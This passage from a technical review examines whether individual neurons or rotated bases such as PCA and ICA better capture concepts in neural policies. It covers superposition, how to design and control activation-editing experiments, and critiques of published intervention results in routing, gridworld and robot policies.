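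When the targets were the neurons of another model, the average score was 0.27 in the original basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original basis did better in all 12 comparisons. For linguistic concepts, its average advantage was 0.018 on grammar and up to 0.054 on ratings of how people perceive what a word refers to. The optimised rotation beat the original neurons for every model and target, generally by a wide margin. One rotation fitted to all 16 concept tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each.

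That last result is encouraging for methods that look for a better basis, because it shows that a single rotation can bring many concepts closer to individual axes. But de Varda and colleagues used labels to find that rotation. Their main comparison is with random and optimised rotations, so it doesn't show how close PCA or ICA would come.

They also followed the neuron advantage through training, using pairs of models that differed only in their random seed. It averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The layer outputs they recorded don't pass through a nonlinear function one neuron at a time, so the usual explanation doesn't apply directly. They suggest the cause may be Adam, a training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately. Adam might also give neurons a slight advantage in routing encoders, even though attention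 decoders generally multiply h by a weight matrix first, which could undo a rotation.

Outliers can exaggerate this effect. de Varda and colleagues left out the first word fragment of each sentence, and sometimes the last, because the hidden vectors for those fragments were often orders of magnitude longer than the others and inflated the results. Liu and Han also had to deal with long vectors before ICA would converge. Checking vector lengths is therefore worthwhile for any of the three bases.

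Researchers do not agree on why favoured axes appear. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes them to the constraints of the task. Chen and Bonner (2026) argue in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* that neurons are the wrong axes to study. They trained ResNet-50, an image network, and tracked the principal components of the finished network back through training. The high-variance components were almost fully developed after one pass through the data, while some of the low-variance ones kept changing until the end. Individual neurons showed no clear division into early and late.

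This result is good evidence that variance is related to the order of learning, but weaker evidence that principal components match concepts. PCA sorts its axes by variance, whereas each neuron probably mixes components that develop at different times, which would hide any order. The result doesn't conflict with the rotation tests, because neurons can match concepts better than random directions do even if the neurons don't develop in a clear order.

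### Steering a policy with single neurons

The studies above used image and language networks. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) matched individual neurons in control policies to properties of an agent's movement, such as its speed or how fast it turns. They ran each trained policy for several episodes and recorded its neurons' activity and the agent's movements, without changing the policy's weights.

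They calculated how strongly different frequencies were present over time in each neuron's output and each movement property, rather than computing ordinary correlations. For each property, they then chose the neuron with the closest pattern. To steer the agent, a person pressed a key that replaced that neuron's output with a constant value. They used the timing of the two signals to choose the value's sign, and usually set its size by trial and error.

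The main test used a simulated car on 20 unfamiliar maps, with obstacles on the road and heavier traffic than in training. One policy reached its destination in 75% of episodes on its own and in 95% when a person could activate its neurons. The average number of collisions and similar events fell from 3.37 to 0.05 per episode. People intervened on an average of 2.55 time steps per episode, compared with 30.58 when they took over the steering and throttle.

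Li and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot that had no information about its surroundings. It travelled about 2.6 times as far through a field of obstacles when a person activated neurons for turning and speed, nearly as far as a robot with vision that had trained on the obstacles.

These results show that changing a few neurons can control a policy in useful ways. The study didn't repeat the matching in a rotated basis, so it doesn't show that neurons are better axes than other directions. Some of the improvement came from people who could see the obstacles and decide what to do. Another weakness of the matching rule is that many neurons in a walking robot could share the rhythm of its steps, and the search always returns one of them.

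Activating a neuron also did not always change only one property. To make a two-legged robot do a backflip, the researchers activated neurons for height, pitch and knee force. They note that this can push the knees unequally and make the robot roll sideways, and the operator then has to activate another neuron to correct the roll. A rotated-basis test would show whether the steering depends on those particular neurons. The analyst would rotate the recorded activity, choose the direction that best matches each property, and check whether moving along it steers the agent equally well.

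### More concepts than dimensions

Changing the basis can't give every concept its own axis if h represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Some concepts must then have overlapping directions, which is usually called superposition.

The formula for the subspace score implies a limit on how well a set of axes can capture many independent concepts. If the concepts are independent, their squared correlations with any one axis add up to at most 1, so their squared subspace scores with m axes add up to at most m. For 256 independent concepts in a policy with 128 dimensions, the average squared score is at most 0.5, or a correlation of at most 0.71 for each concept if the scores are equal. This limit applies to PCA, ICA and linear probes.

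The overlap between any two concepts can still be small. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a result called the Welch bound. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, it implies that the average squared dot product between two different directions is at least

(d − m)/(m(d − 1)).

For 256 directions in 128 dimensions, this squared overlap is 1/255, a dot product of about 0.06. Each overlap is small, but every concept has 255 of them, and together they can add as much variance to the concept's reading as the concept itself does.

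A policy can still use such concepts if few are present at once. Suppose three concepts have write directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each concept is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. When only the first is present, the dot products of h with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if the concepts are independent and equally common, the linear subspace score for each is only 0.82, no matter how rarely they occur. The scores can therefore understate what a nonlinear decoder could recover. When all three concepts are present, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none is present, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

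Superposition also makes interventions less precise. In the same example, adding the first concept's write direction to h lowers the dot products for the other two by 0.5 each. Miller and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to try to reduce such side effects in a language model. They penalised overlap between the features and then retrained the model around them. Accuracy on school maths problems stayed about the same, and they report that changes to one feature disturbed the others less. An analyst studying a frozen policy can't use this approach, because it changes the network.

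There is no direct evidence of superposition in the routing encoders. An effective rank of about 15 doesn't rule it out, since the policies may respond to many properties that are missing from Afifi's concept bank. But superposition alone wouldn't explain why UNIMPMOE scores lower than UNIMP on single axes and nearly matches it on a subspace. Crowding too many concepts into too few dimensions should lower the subspace scores too, even with every axis included. Held-out scores for both encoders at several values of k would show whether UNIMPMOE matches UNIMP once enough axes are included or scores lower however many are used.

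## Designing the intervention: direction, step size, readout and controls

To test whether a policy uses an axis that matches a concept, the analyst adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden vector,

h′ = h + αv,

and runs the rest of the policy on h′ instead of h. The result depends heavily on v, on α and on the readout, which is whatever the analyst measures afterwards. One obvious readout gives the predicted result for every policy, including one that ignores h completely.

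### Setting up the edit

The analyst splits the inputs in two and then works as follows:

1. On the first split, fit the axes and correlate each score with the concept. The sign of the correlation is the prediction.
2. Choose v, either a principal axis or the write direction of an independent component.
3. On the second split, compute h for each input and form h′ for several values of α, both positive and negative.
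4. Run the rest of the policy on each h′, keeping the input and any random seed the same.
5. Compare the readout with its value at α = 0.

The signs of the axes are arbitrary, so an analyst who predicts the direction of the effect only after seeing the result could count any consistent change as a success. If the reported correlation of −1.00 between ATT's PC1 and route openness is right, for example, the analyst can predict beforehand that a positive step along PC1 should make the policy act as if routes were closed.

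In a routing policy, the analyst must also decide which customers' vectors to edit. If the axis comes from averaged vectors, adding αv to all 50 customer vectors moves the average by αv, but adding it to one moves the average by only αv/50.

A value of α that is ordinary on one axis can be extreme on another. In the worked example, the scores on PC1 and PC2 have standard deviations of 3 and 1, so a step of length 3 is one standard deviation on PC1 and three on PC2. Expressing α in standard deviations of the score is therefore better. For a principal component, a step of one standard deviation adds √λ times the axis. For an independent component with a variance of one, it adds the write direction itself.

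*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this convention for networks that generate traffic scenarios. It starts from the mean hidden vector and moves one coordinate at a time from −3 to 3 standard deviations. It then correlates the step size with the change in each physical property and fits a curve to check whether the response is linear.

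Starting from the mean is convenient, but the network may never produce that vector. In the worked example the mean is (0, 0), which isn't one of the four possible hidden vectors. Editing the vectors of real inputs avoids this, but the step size still matters. Because s₁ is always −1 or +1, moving (−1, 1) by two standard deviations along s₁'s write direction gives (3, 3), which the policy produces, while moving it by one gives (1, 2), which the policy never produces. For a yes-or-no concept, one sensible edit is therefore to shift the score by the distance between inputs with and without the concept, raising it only on inputs that lack the concept and lowering it only on inputs that have it.

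### Three readouts

The first option is to fit a probe for the concept on unedited hidden vectors and apply it to the edited vector h′. This takes little compute, but it does not run the rest of the policy.

The second is a probe at a later layer, fitted there on unedited runs. The analyst runs the policy from h′ up to that layer and applies the probe. A change in the probe's output shows that the edit reached the later layer, but not that the action depends on it. The evidence is weaker still in a transformer, because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The later layer therefore receives a direct copy of αv, and the probe may respond to that copy even if the edit did not change the outputs of the layers in between.

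The third is the policy's actions. The analyst has to decide in advance how the concept should affect behaviour. For instance, if an edit makes routes look open, the policy should become more likely to end a route far from the depot, because a vehicle on an open route doesn't have to drive back. The probability of each next stop is a more sensitive measure than the stop the policy chooses, since the probabilities can shift without changing the choice.

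Whole routes are harder to compare because one changed stop puts the policy in a different situation at every later stop. The analyst can avoid this by replaying the original route and comparing the probabilities at each step. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) measures both next-stop predictions and whole routes, comparing whole routes by the longest list of stops that appear in the same order before and after the edit.

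The decoder affects what an action readout can show. Editing h doesn't change the mask in HARD-MASK, so the policy would still avoid customers whose time windows have closed, even if the edit removed all information about time windows from h. A RECOURSE policy could visit those customers, but its decoder also receives the remaining capacity and time slack directly. Editing h doesn't change those inputs, so the policy may react less than the analyst expects.

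The choice of readout can change the conclusion. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), two networks for a car-racing task identified concepts such as a left turn with similar accuracy (93% and 90%). But the concept that was present accounted for 90% of the effect on actions in the first network and 33% in the second.

### Why a probe on the edited vector can succeed for any policy

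Let c be the concept and let a be the list of covariances between c and each number in h. A least-squares probe has the weights

w = C⁻¹a,

where C is the covariance matrix of h. Adding αv to h changes the probe's output by αw·v.

Suppose v is a principal axis u, so that Cu = λu. Then C⁻¹u = u/λ, and

w·u = a·u/λ = cov(c, z)/λ,

where z is the score on that axis. Because λ is positive, w·u has the same sign as the correlation between c and z, which is the sign the analyst recorded in step 1.

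Now suppose v is the write direction of an independent component with a variance of one. If r is its read direction and y its score, then v = Cr, and

w·v = a·C⁻¹Cr = a·r = cov(c, y).

In both cases, a step in the predicted direction always changes the probe's output with the predicted sign. The formulas don't involve the layers after h, so this would be true even if the decoder chose stops at random.

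A step of one standard deviation along a component changes the probe's output by the correlation between the component's score and the concept, multiplied by the concept's standard deviation, so the size of the change adds no new information. In the worked example, such a step along PC1 raises the probe for s₁ by 0.71, the value already in the correlation table.

Random directions don't expose this problem, and can even make the empty result look convincing. For s₁ in the worked example, the correlation between s₁ and the projection onto v has the same sign as (2, 1)·v, while the change in the probe has the same sign as (2, −1)·v. These two vectors are 53 degrees apart, so the signs disagree for 53/180, or about 30%, of random directions. The principal axes would pass 100% of the time and random directions about 70%, although neither result involves the policy. An untrained policy is a better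 check, because its principal axes would also pass 100% of the time.

The guarantee holds exactly only when the analyst fits a least-squares probe to the same vectors as the axes. It can fail in three situations:

- Regularisation. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, in effect adds a constant κ to every eigenvalue. For a principal axis, w·u becomes cov(c, z)/(λ + κ), which still has the right sign. For an ICA write direction the sign can change. With κ = 1 in the worked example, a step along s₁'s write direction raises the probe for s₂ by 0.20, although the covariance is zero. Penalties that push small weights to zero can change the sign for principal axes too.
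- New data. If the probe comes from a different sample, u is no longer an exact eigenvector of that sample's covariance matrix. The signs can then disagree, mostly where the correlation is weak.
- Nonlinear probes. The response depends on the starting vector, and a large step can take h outside the range on which the analyst fitted the probe. Logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no concepts, has linear weights but minimises a different error, so the formulas hold only approximately.

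A failure in any of these situations reflects the sample or the probe, and the first readout still doesn't test the policy. Afifi reports neither the readout nor the step size, so the preprint's intervention results could come from a probe on the edited vectors.

### Side effects

An edit can move the target concept as predicted and still be a poor test, because it may move other concepts too. In the worked example we can calculate the side effects exactly, by taking the dot product of each edit with the read directions (2, −1)/3 for s₁ and (−1, 2)/3 for s₂:

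| What the analyst adds to h | Change in s₁ | Change in s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| PC1, one standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PC2, one standard deviation | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Write direction for s₁, (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Read direction for s₁, (2, −1)/3 | 5/9 | −4/9 |

A step along PC1 moves both concepts equally, so any change in the action could come from either. A step along the write direction moves only s₁, whereas a step along the read direction also lowers s₂ by 0.8 for each unit it raises s₁.

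In the earlier policy that turns according to the sign of s₁ − s₂, a step along PC1 never changes the action. An analyst who tested only PC1 might conclude that the policy doesn't use s₁, although a step along s₁'s write direction would show that it does.

Smaller steps don't make an edit more selective. Miller and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far the output after an edit departs from the output of an isolated edit. Part of the bound is proportional to the squared step size times the total squared overlap between the edited feature and all the others. Doubling the step quadruples both that part and the squared size of the intended change, so in a linear model the ratio of side effects to intended effects stays the same. The main reason to prefer small steps is that they keep h closer to vectors the policy normally produces.

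### Controls

The simplest control is a step of the same length as αv in a random direction. The analyst could test 100 random directions, for example, and require the chosen axis to have a larger effect than at least 95 of them.

However, edits of equal length can differ in how unusual they are. If 15 of 128 dimensions hold nearly all the variance, a random direction has on average 88% of its squared length outside them. The edited vector may be many standard deviations from anything the policy normally produces, which exaggerates the random direction's effect, or those other dimensions may have little influence on the policy's output, which hides it. A second set of random directions can match the step in standard deviations instead. Each is a sum of the one-standard-deviation steps along all the axes, with random weights whose squares add up to one. An axis with a larger effect than both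 sets is more convincing than one with a larger effect than only the first.

To test whether an edit is specific, the analyst measures every concept in the bank after each edit, including those unrelated to the target. If a step meant to make routes look open also makes the policy act as if customers had ordered more, the axis isn't specific to route openness. As with the correlation table, this comparison works best when the labels are uncorrelated in the sample.

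Testing both signs of α helps to separate the concept from general damage. If f(α) is the average readout after a step of α, the directional effect is

(f(α) − f(−α))/2,

and the part that doesn't depend on direction is

(f(α) + f(−α))/2 − f(0).

Suppose a route's cost is 10 without an edit and 12 after a step of one standard deviation in either direction. The directional effect is 0 and the change common to both directions is 2, so the edit has only made the policy worse. Testing several step sizes also shows whether the response grows steadily with step size. An effect that appears at half a standard deviation is stronger evidence about normal behaviour than one that appears only at three.

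Testing an edit on many inputs can give a false sense of certainty. When the response is nearly linear, an edit moves the readout the same way on every input, so 64 successes out of 64 could all come from guessing one sign correctly by chance. The number of independent directions matters more, because the probability that eight directions would all have the predicted sign by chance is only 1 in 256.

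The analyst can also repeat the whole test on an untrained policy, using axes fitted to that policy's hidden vectors. This is especially useful with a probe at a later layer, because random layers can also pass information along. *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (2026), a study of networks that predict how cars move, matches each untrained encoder to a trained one with the same architecture and starting seed. It uses 36 untrained encoders, one for each combination of vehicle, dataset and seed, so the baseline doesn't depend on a single set of random weights.

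### Edits that leave the natural distribution

An edited vector may be one that the policy would never produce from any input. In that case, its response shows what it can do, but not necessarily what it normally does. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common ways of editing language models and found that all three produced vectors outside the natural distribution, even when the methods changed the output as intended with high accuracy.

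They measure the departure with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance the edited vectors must move to match a set of natural ones. The natural vectors should have the concept values the edit was meant to produce. In the worked example, suppose the analyst edits the two hidden vectors with s₁ = −1, aiming for the two with s₁ = +1. Moving them one standard deviation along the write direction leaves each √5 ≈ 2.24 from its target. Two standard deviations reduce the distance to zero, and three raise it to 2.24 again.

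With real data the distance is never zero, so Grant and colleagues compare it with the distance between two sets of natural vectors. They also use measures that score each vector separately. One fits PCA to a natural vector's nearest neighbours and measures how far the edited vector lies outside the space spanned by the components. Another measures how well a weighted average of nearby natural vectors reproduces the edited one. An edit can pass the comparison between sets even if a few of its vectors are far from anything natural, so the individual measures are worth reporting too.

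Some departures are harmless. If W is the weight matrix of the next layer and Wδ = 0, adding δ to h has no effect on that layer or anything after it, provided the policy uses h nowhere else. Grant and colleagues also consider some new combinations of familiar values harmless. Suppose the policy distinguishes only between tight and loose time windows, and tightness tends to rise with capacity pressure. Copying a slightly lower tightness from another instance could create a combination of tightness and capacity pressure that never occurs naturally, but the policy would behave normally if the windows still counted as tight.

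The harmful edits are those that activate a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that gives class A a positive score and class B a score of zero. Each class has two possible hidden vectors. Adding the difference between the class means to the class B vectors makes the network classify both as A, with scores of 0.5 and 0.25. But the score of 0.5 comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for all four natural vectors, so the edit has the predicted effect through a mechanism that the network does not use for natural inputs.

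As a check, they project the edited vector onto the region between the natural class A vectors, which switches off the silent unit and reduces the score to zero. This test is stricter than it looks because the projected vector lies halfway between the two class A vectors and isn't natural either. The projection also removes the effect in the second case, where the edit used only a unit that class A normally activates. Failing the check is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway.

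An edit can also have an effect that appears only in some situations. In a larger version of the same network, the edited vector still gives class A while a second signal is below 0.75, but gives a third class above that. A natural vector switches to the third class only when the signal exceeds 1.25. In a routing policy, an edit to the encoder's output could leave the next stop unchanged but alter a later one, when the vehicle is nearly full. Testing many points along each route reduces the risk of missing such an effect, but no finite set of tests can eliminate it.

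Swapping values between inputs doesn't always keep vectors natural, either. In the worked example, copying the PC1 score of (3, 3) into (1, −1) gives (4, 2), which never occurs. Copying the score for s₁ always gives one of the four natural vectors, because every combination of s₁ and s₂ occurs. Grant and colleagues prove that, in general, swaps always stay within the set of natural vectors only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Truly independent components satisfy this condition, which is a practical advantage of ICA. PCA scores often don't satisfy it, because they are only uncorrelated.

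### The dispute over misleading directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap along a single direction can mislead. In the paper's example, a network copies its input x to its output. Its hidden vector is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the network normally uses only the third.

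Suppose the analyst copies the projection onto v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works even though v doesn't involve the third number. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is normally 0. Because v combines them, the swap uses the difference in the first number to change the second, which changes the output by a route the network never uses.

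Principal axes offer some protection against this. If h never varies along a direction, every principal axis with positive variance is perpendicular to that direction. ICA write directions are also perpendicular to it, because they have the form Cr. In this example PC1 is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and swapping along it gives (5, 0, 5), a natural vector. The protection is weaker in practice, because nearly dormant directions still vary a little and can appear in the lowest-variance components. A direction learned by optimising the policy's output has no such protection.

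Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence that names two people and then repeats one name, and the correct answer was the other name. They learned a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping the activity along this direction between sentences reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, while swapping the layer's entire activity increased it by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that could affect the output of the next weights, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

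They found a more credible direction at the point where the outputs of all earlier layers are added together. Swapping along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. With the same restriction, the reduction was still 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such effects illusions and regard them as ordinary facts about how networks represent information along several numbers at once. They also show that in the copying network the third number, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful direction, appears to fail the test. They calculate that a swap keeps only 20% of its effect after removing the part that the output weights map to zero.

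That calculation depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues don't rescale it, and the same calculation then gives 40% for the misleading direction, which makes it look better than the faithful one. With rescaling, both keep 100%. (Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the faithful direction look worse, but applying the swap formula directly gives an output of exactly 5.) The network has a single output, so only one direction in h affects it, and every connected direction reduces to that one. The example therefore illustrates the problem well but can't show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

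Wu and colleagues' second objection concerns the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping in the single layer changed the model's final answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model solves the original task 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part that consistently shifts the preference by about half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Both points seem reasonable. The low rate makes this a weak example of an apparently successful swap, but the contrast with the −8% for the whole layer still needs an explanation.

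A successful edit along a direction shows that the policy can respond to the edited vector. To claim that the policy normally uses the direction, the analyst also needs to show that the connected part of the direction varies across natural inputs.

### Editing a concept spread over several axes

A step along one axis may be a weak test of a distributed concept. The earlier concept has a correlation of 0.45 with each of four axes, so moving one standard deviation along one of them raises the best linear prediction of the concept by 0.45 of its standard deviation. A step of the same length split equally among the four axes, half a standard deviation along each, raises it by 0.90. A single-axis edit could therefore have a small effect even if the policy depends heavily on the concept.

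An alternative to adding a fixed step is to copy the contents of the whole subspace from another input. With k components, read directions r₁ to rₖ and write directions v₁ to vₖ, the edit is

h′ = h + Σⱼ [rⱼ·(h_source − h)]vⱼ.

The source supplies the values in the subspace, and the original input supplies everything else. If the source has open routes and the original has closed ones, the policy should act as if the routes were open while responding normally to the original customers and their demands.

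The intervention needs a control for the size of the subspace, k. When k equals the number of dimensions in h, the edit replaces h entirely, so anything the policy takes from h comes from the source. The edit then succeeds for every concept without showing where any of them is located. The analyst should compare the result with those from random subspaces of the same size, and check that unrelated concepts keep their original values. As a complementary test, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) keeps the subspace and randomises all the other dimensions to see whether the subspace is enough on its own.

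Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace instead of taking it from PCA or ICA. The analyst first writes down a simple hypothesis about how the policy works, such as "if routes are open, ignore the cost of returning to the depot". DAS then freezes the policy and trains a rotation of its hidden space so that swapping the first k rotated coordinates between two inputs produces the outputs the hypothesis predicts. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new input pairs for which the output matches the prediction.

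The original form of DAS uses perpendicular directions, so it can't always isolate a concept. In the worked example, copying s₁ from (1, −1) into (−1, 1) should give h = (3, 3). No swap along a single direction with perpendicular projections can do this, because it moves h by at most 2.83, the distance between the two starting vectors, and (3, 3) is 4.47 away from (−1, 1). Swapping along the read direction sets s₁ to the correct value of 1 but changes s₂ from 1 to −0.6. This swap would still get a perfect score if the policy's output depends only on s₁. A more general version of DAS allows any invertible matrix, so it avoids this restriction.

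Learning a direction from outputs also risks overfitting. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, learned a direction for a person's gender in the language model GPT-J from training pairs that differed mainly in words such as "her" and "his". The direction generalised well to harder sentences and to French, whereas directions from ordinary probes failed the swap test. Fabien also tested each direction on prompts about politics and facts, because a swap test alone doesn't penalise a direction that carries more than the intended concept.

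According to a later note to the post, the learned direction worked much less well on web text with the names and pronouns swapped automatically, while the difference in means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests. Both results suggest checking a learned direction on data that differ from the training pairs in more than wording.

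Nonlinear maps make a good score much easier to obtain. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map between hidden vectors and the hypothesis can be any invertible function, almost any hypothesis that gives the right outputs can fit almost any network perfectly. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden vectors, that for every possible output there is a hidden vector at each layer that produces it, and that the network solves the task. A sufficiently flexible map can then handle each input separately and make the swaps give whatever outputs the hypothesis predicts, so the good score comes from the map rather than from the network's own computation.

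The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. But in practice, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the same kind of name-completion task, using networks from the Pythia family of language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps scored nearly 100% only on a fully trained model, so restricting the map to be linear makes the result more informative.

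A high score from a flexible map is hard to interpret without a reference. An analyst who uses such a map on a routing policy should run the same search, with the same map and the same amount of training, on an encoder with random weights. If the score is just as high there, the trained policy's score isn't evidence that training produced the structure in the hypothesis.

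## What interventions on trained policies have shown

### The routing result

In the last step of the encoder study, Afifi shifted the hidden vector along each axis that matched a concept and checked whether the concept moved as predicted. Concept-level success was 1.00 for all six variants, but direction-level success was only 0.48 to 0.59. The aligned-perturbation correlation was small or negative for the principal axes of both graph encoders. Afifi concludes from the perfect concept-level scores that the matches are causal, and considers the weaker results consistent with distributed coding.

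The preprint doesn't state the step size, the readout, how it defines the two success rates, or the score expected by chance. We can still work out what some plausible definitions of those rates would imply.

If direction-level success is the share of axes that move their concept with the predicted sign, guessing would score 0.50 on average, near the bottom of the reported range. Whether 0.59 is better than guessing depends on how many axes Afifi tested. With 16 independent axes, eight from PCA and eight from ICA, scores from guessing would have a standard deviation of 0.125, so guessing could easily produce 0.59. With about 120 axes, 0.59 would be two standard deviations above 0.50, but even that test would be lenient because 0.59 is the highest of several scores.

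If a concept counts as a success when at least one of eight axes moves it the right way, eight coin flips would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. If the bank had 12 concepts, coin flips would give a perfect score in all six variants about 75% of the time.

Another possible definition tests each concept only on its best-matching axis. A least-squares probe on the edited vector would then give a perfect score for any policy, as the sign derivation above showed. That score would clearly beat chance, because guessing would get all 12 concepts right in a given variant only once in 4,096 attempts, but it would be impressive only if the readout depended on the decoder.

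The direction-level scores make it unlikely that the readout was a least-squares probe fitted to the same vectors as the principal axes, because that probe would have given those axes a direction-level score of 1.00 too. With a probe fitted to other instances, axes that barely correlate with a concept would succeed only about half the time. If a tenth of the pairs of axes and concepts had strong correlations and always succeeded, and the rest succeeded half the time, the direction-level score would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the best axis for each concept would still succeed every time. An ordinary probe could therefore produce both of the reported results without the decoder running.

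### Does distributed coding explain the low scores?

Afifi suggests that direction-level success is low because a single axis captures only part of the signal in the graph encoders. But a partial axis should produce a weaker change, not one in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of a concept spread evenly over four axes, a step along one axis had half the effect of an equal step split among all four, but the effect always had the right sign. Afifi's explanation could work if a change had to exceed some minimum size to count as a success, but the preprint doesn't mention a minimum.

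The correlations raise a similar problem. If they compare the size of the push with the size of the response, they shouldn't depend on how much the concept changes per unit of push. A concept that rises by 0.1 per unit and one that rises by 10 both have a correlation of 1 with the push. Noise can pull the correlation towards zero, but a reliably negative value means that the concept fell as the push grew, when it should have risen.

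The pattern across encoders doesn't fit well either. By Afifi's scores, UNIMPMOE spreads several constraint families over more axes than UNIMP does, yet both have small or negative correlations. If the graph encoders' PC1 really has a correlation of 0.98 with time windows, a step along that axis alone should produce almost the full response for at least that concept.

A more promising version of the explanation is that a step along an axis shared by several concepts moves all of them, and the side effects can outweigh the intended effect. Suppose a policy's output in the worked example is s₁ − 2s₂. A step of one standard deviation along PC1 raises both concepts by 0.71, so the output changes by 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71. The output falls even though PC1 correlates positively with s₁ and the output increases with s₁.

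This can happen only if the readout depends on several concepts, as an action usually does. A step along the ICA write direction for s₁ would avoid it, so a much higher score for ICA than for PCA would support this account. Afifi plots the two methods separately but gives a single range in the text, without saying which method it covers.

Several other causes could also produce scores near 0.50:

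- The arbitrary signs of the axes may not match. If the predictions came from one fit and the edited axes from another, about half the predictions would be reversed.
- The decoder may not use the axis. Any changes in its output would then be small, with no consistent sign. This is more likely for constraints that HARD-MASK already enforces.
- The steps may be too large, so that the edited vectors fall outside the region where the policy behaves normally.

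*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that could help test the last possibility. The usual edit moves in a straight line between two hidden vectors, while manifold steering follows the curved surface on which the policy's own hidden vectors lie. For example, suppose h moves along a half-circle from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) as a customer's deadline gets later. The straight path passes through (0, 0), which the policy never produces, while the curved path passes through (0, 1), the policy's vector for a deadline halfway between. If the routing edits failed along straight paths but worked along curved ones, the failures would likely be due to vectors that the policy never produces.

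Afifi reports no interventions with random directions or untrained encoders, so 0.50 also has no measured baseline. The later check on problems with 100 customers covers the decoder study but not the intervention.

### A gridworld agent whose response depends on context

Even when a policy relies completely on a concept, the effect of editing that concept may have the predicted sign only half the time. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, a 2023 blog post, illustrates how this can happen in MemoryDT, a small transformer trained on recordings of an agent in a simple grid. The agent starts next to a key or a ball, which serves as its instruction. It then walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object, which may be on either side.

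Changing the instruction always reverses the correct turn, but the direction depends on where the key is. Changing the instruction from ball to key should make the agent turn left if the key is on the left and right if it is on the right. An analyst who predicted that a more key-like hidden vector always favours left would be right half the time, and the average effect would be zero.

The same thing could happen in routing if the readout is an action. Making time windows look tighter might lead a policy to visit one customer sooner because its deadline is close, and another later because other deadlines are more urgent. The analyst would have to predict the sign of the effect separately for each situation.

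The MemoryDT analysis avoids this problem by treating each combination of instruction, object positions and requested reward separately. MemoryDT takes a target reward as an input, and when the target is low, its output mostly favors the wrong turn. MemoryDT's input vector is a sum of learned vectors, one for each item the agent can see, such as a key at a particular position. The analysis applied PCA to six of these vectors, all for positions where the instruction can appear. PC1 accounted for 60% of their variance and separated keys from balls regardless of position. The six vectors were chosen using knowledge of the task, so the search depended more on labels than PCA on all the recorded hidden vectors would.

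The readout was the difference between the transformer's scores for turning left and turning right. The reference points were the original observation and one with the instruction swapped. Adding two objects of the opposite kind to the original observation, at other positions where an instruction might appear, mostly had 80 to 90% of the effect of a real swap. The post then reports setting the projection onto PC1 directly to a range of values. The left–right difference followed nearly the same curves as with the added objects, which is good evidence that those objects worked by changing the projection onto PC1.

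Reversing the sign of the projection often reversed the preferred turn. The reversal failed for one arrangement of the objects when the requested reward was high, because MemoryDT had not learned the task's rule perfectly. The added objects also worked on a closely related second model. Both models are very small, and a comparison with random directions would have made the direct edits more convincing. But the study measures the policy's preference between actions, and the expected effect is known for each situation. Neither is clear in the routing study.

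### Edits of equal size in robot policies

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of PCA and ICA edits. It uses two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA represents each movement as a series of discrete symbols. π0.5 passes information from a vision-language network to an "action expert", a network that produces continuous movements.

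Jin and colleagues used the path of the robot's hand to find key moments in simulated runs, such as grasping or releasing an object. For each policy, they fitted 64 principal components, 64 independent components and a sparse autoencoder, and drew 64 random perpendicular directions. From each set, they chose the direction whose score changed most distinctively around a task's key moments. They chose one of the numbers in h the same way. They also computed the difference between the mean hidden vectors inside and outside the key moments, which gave a single direction and so required no selection.

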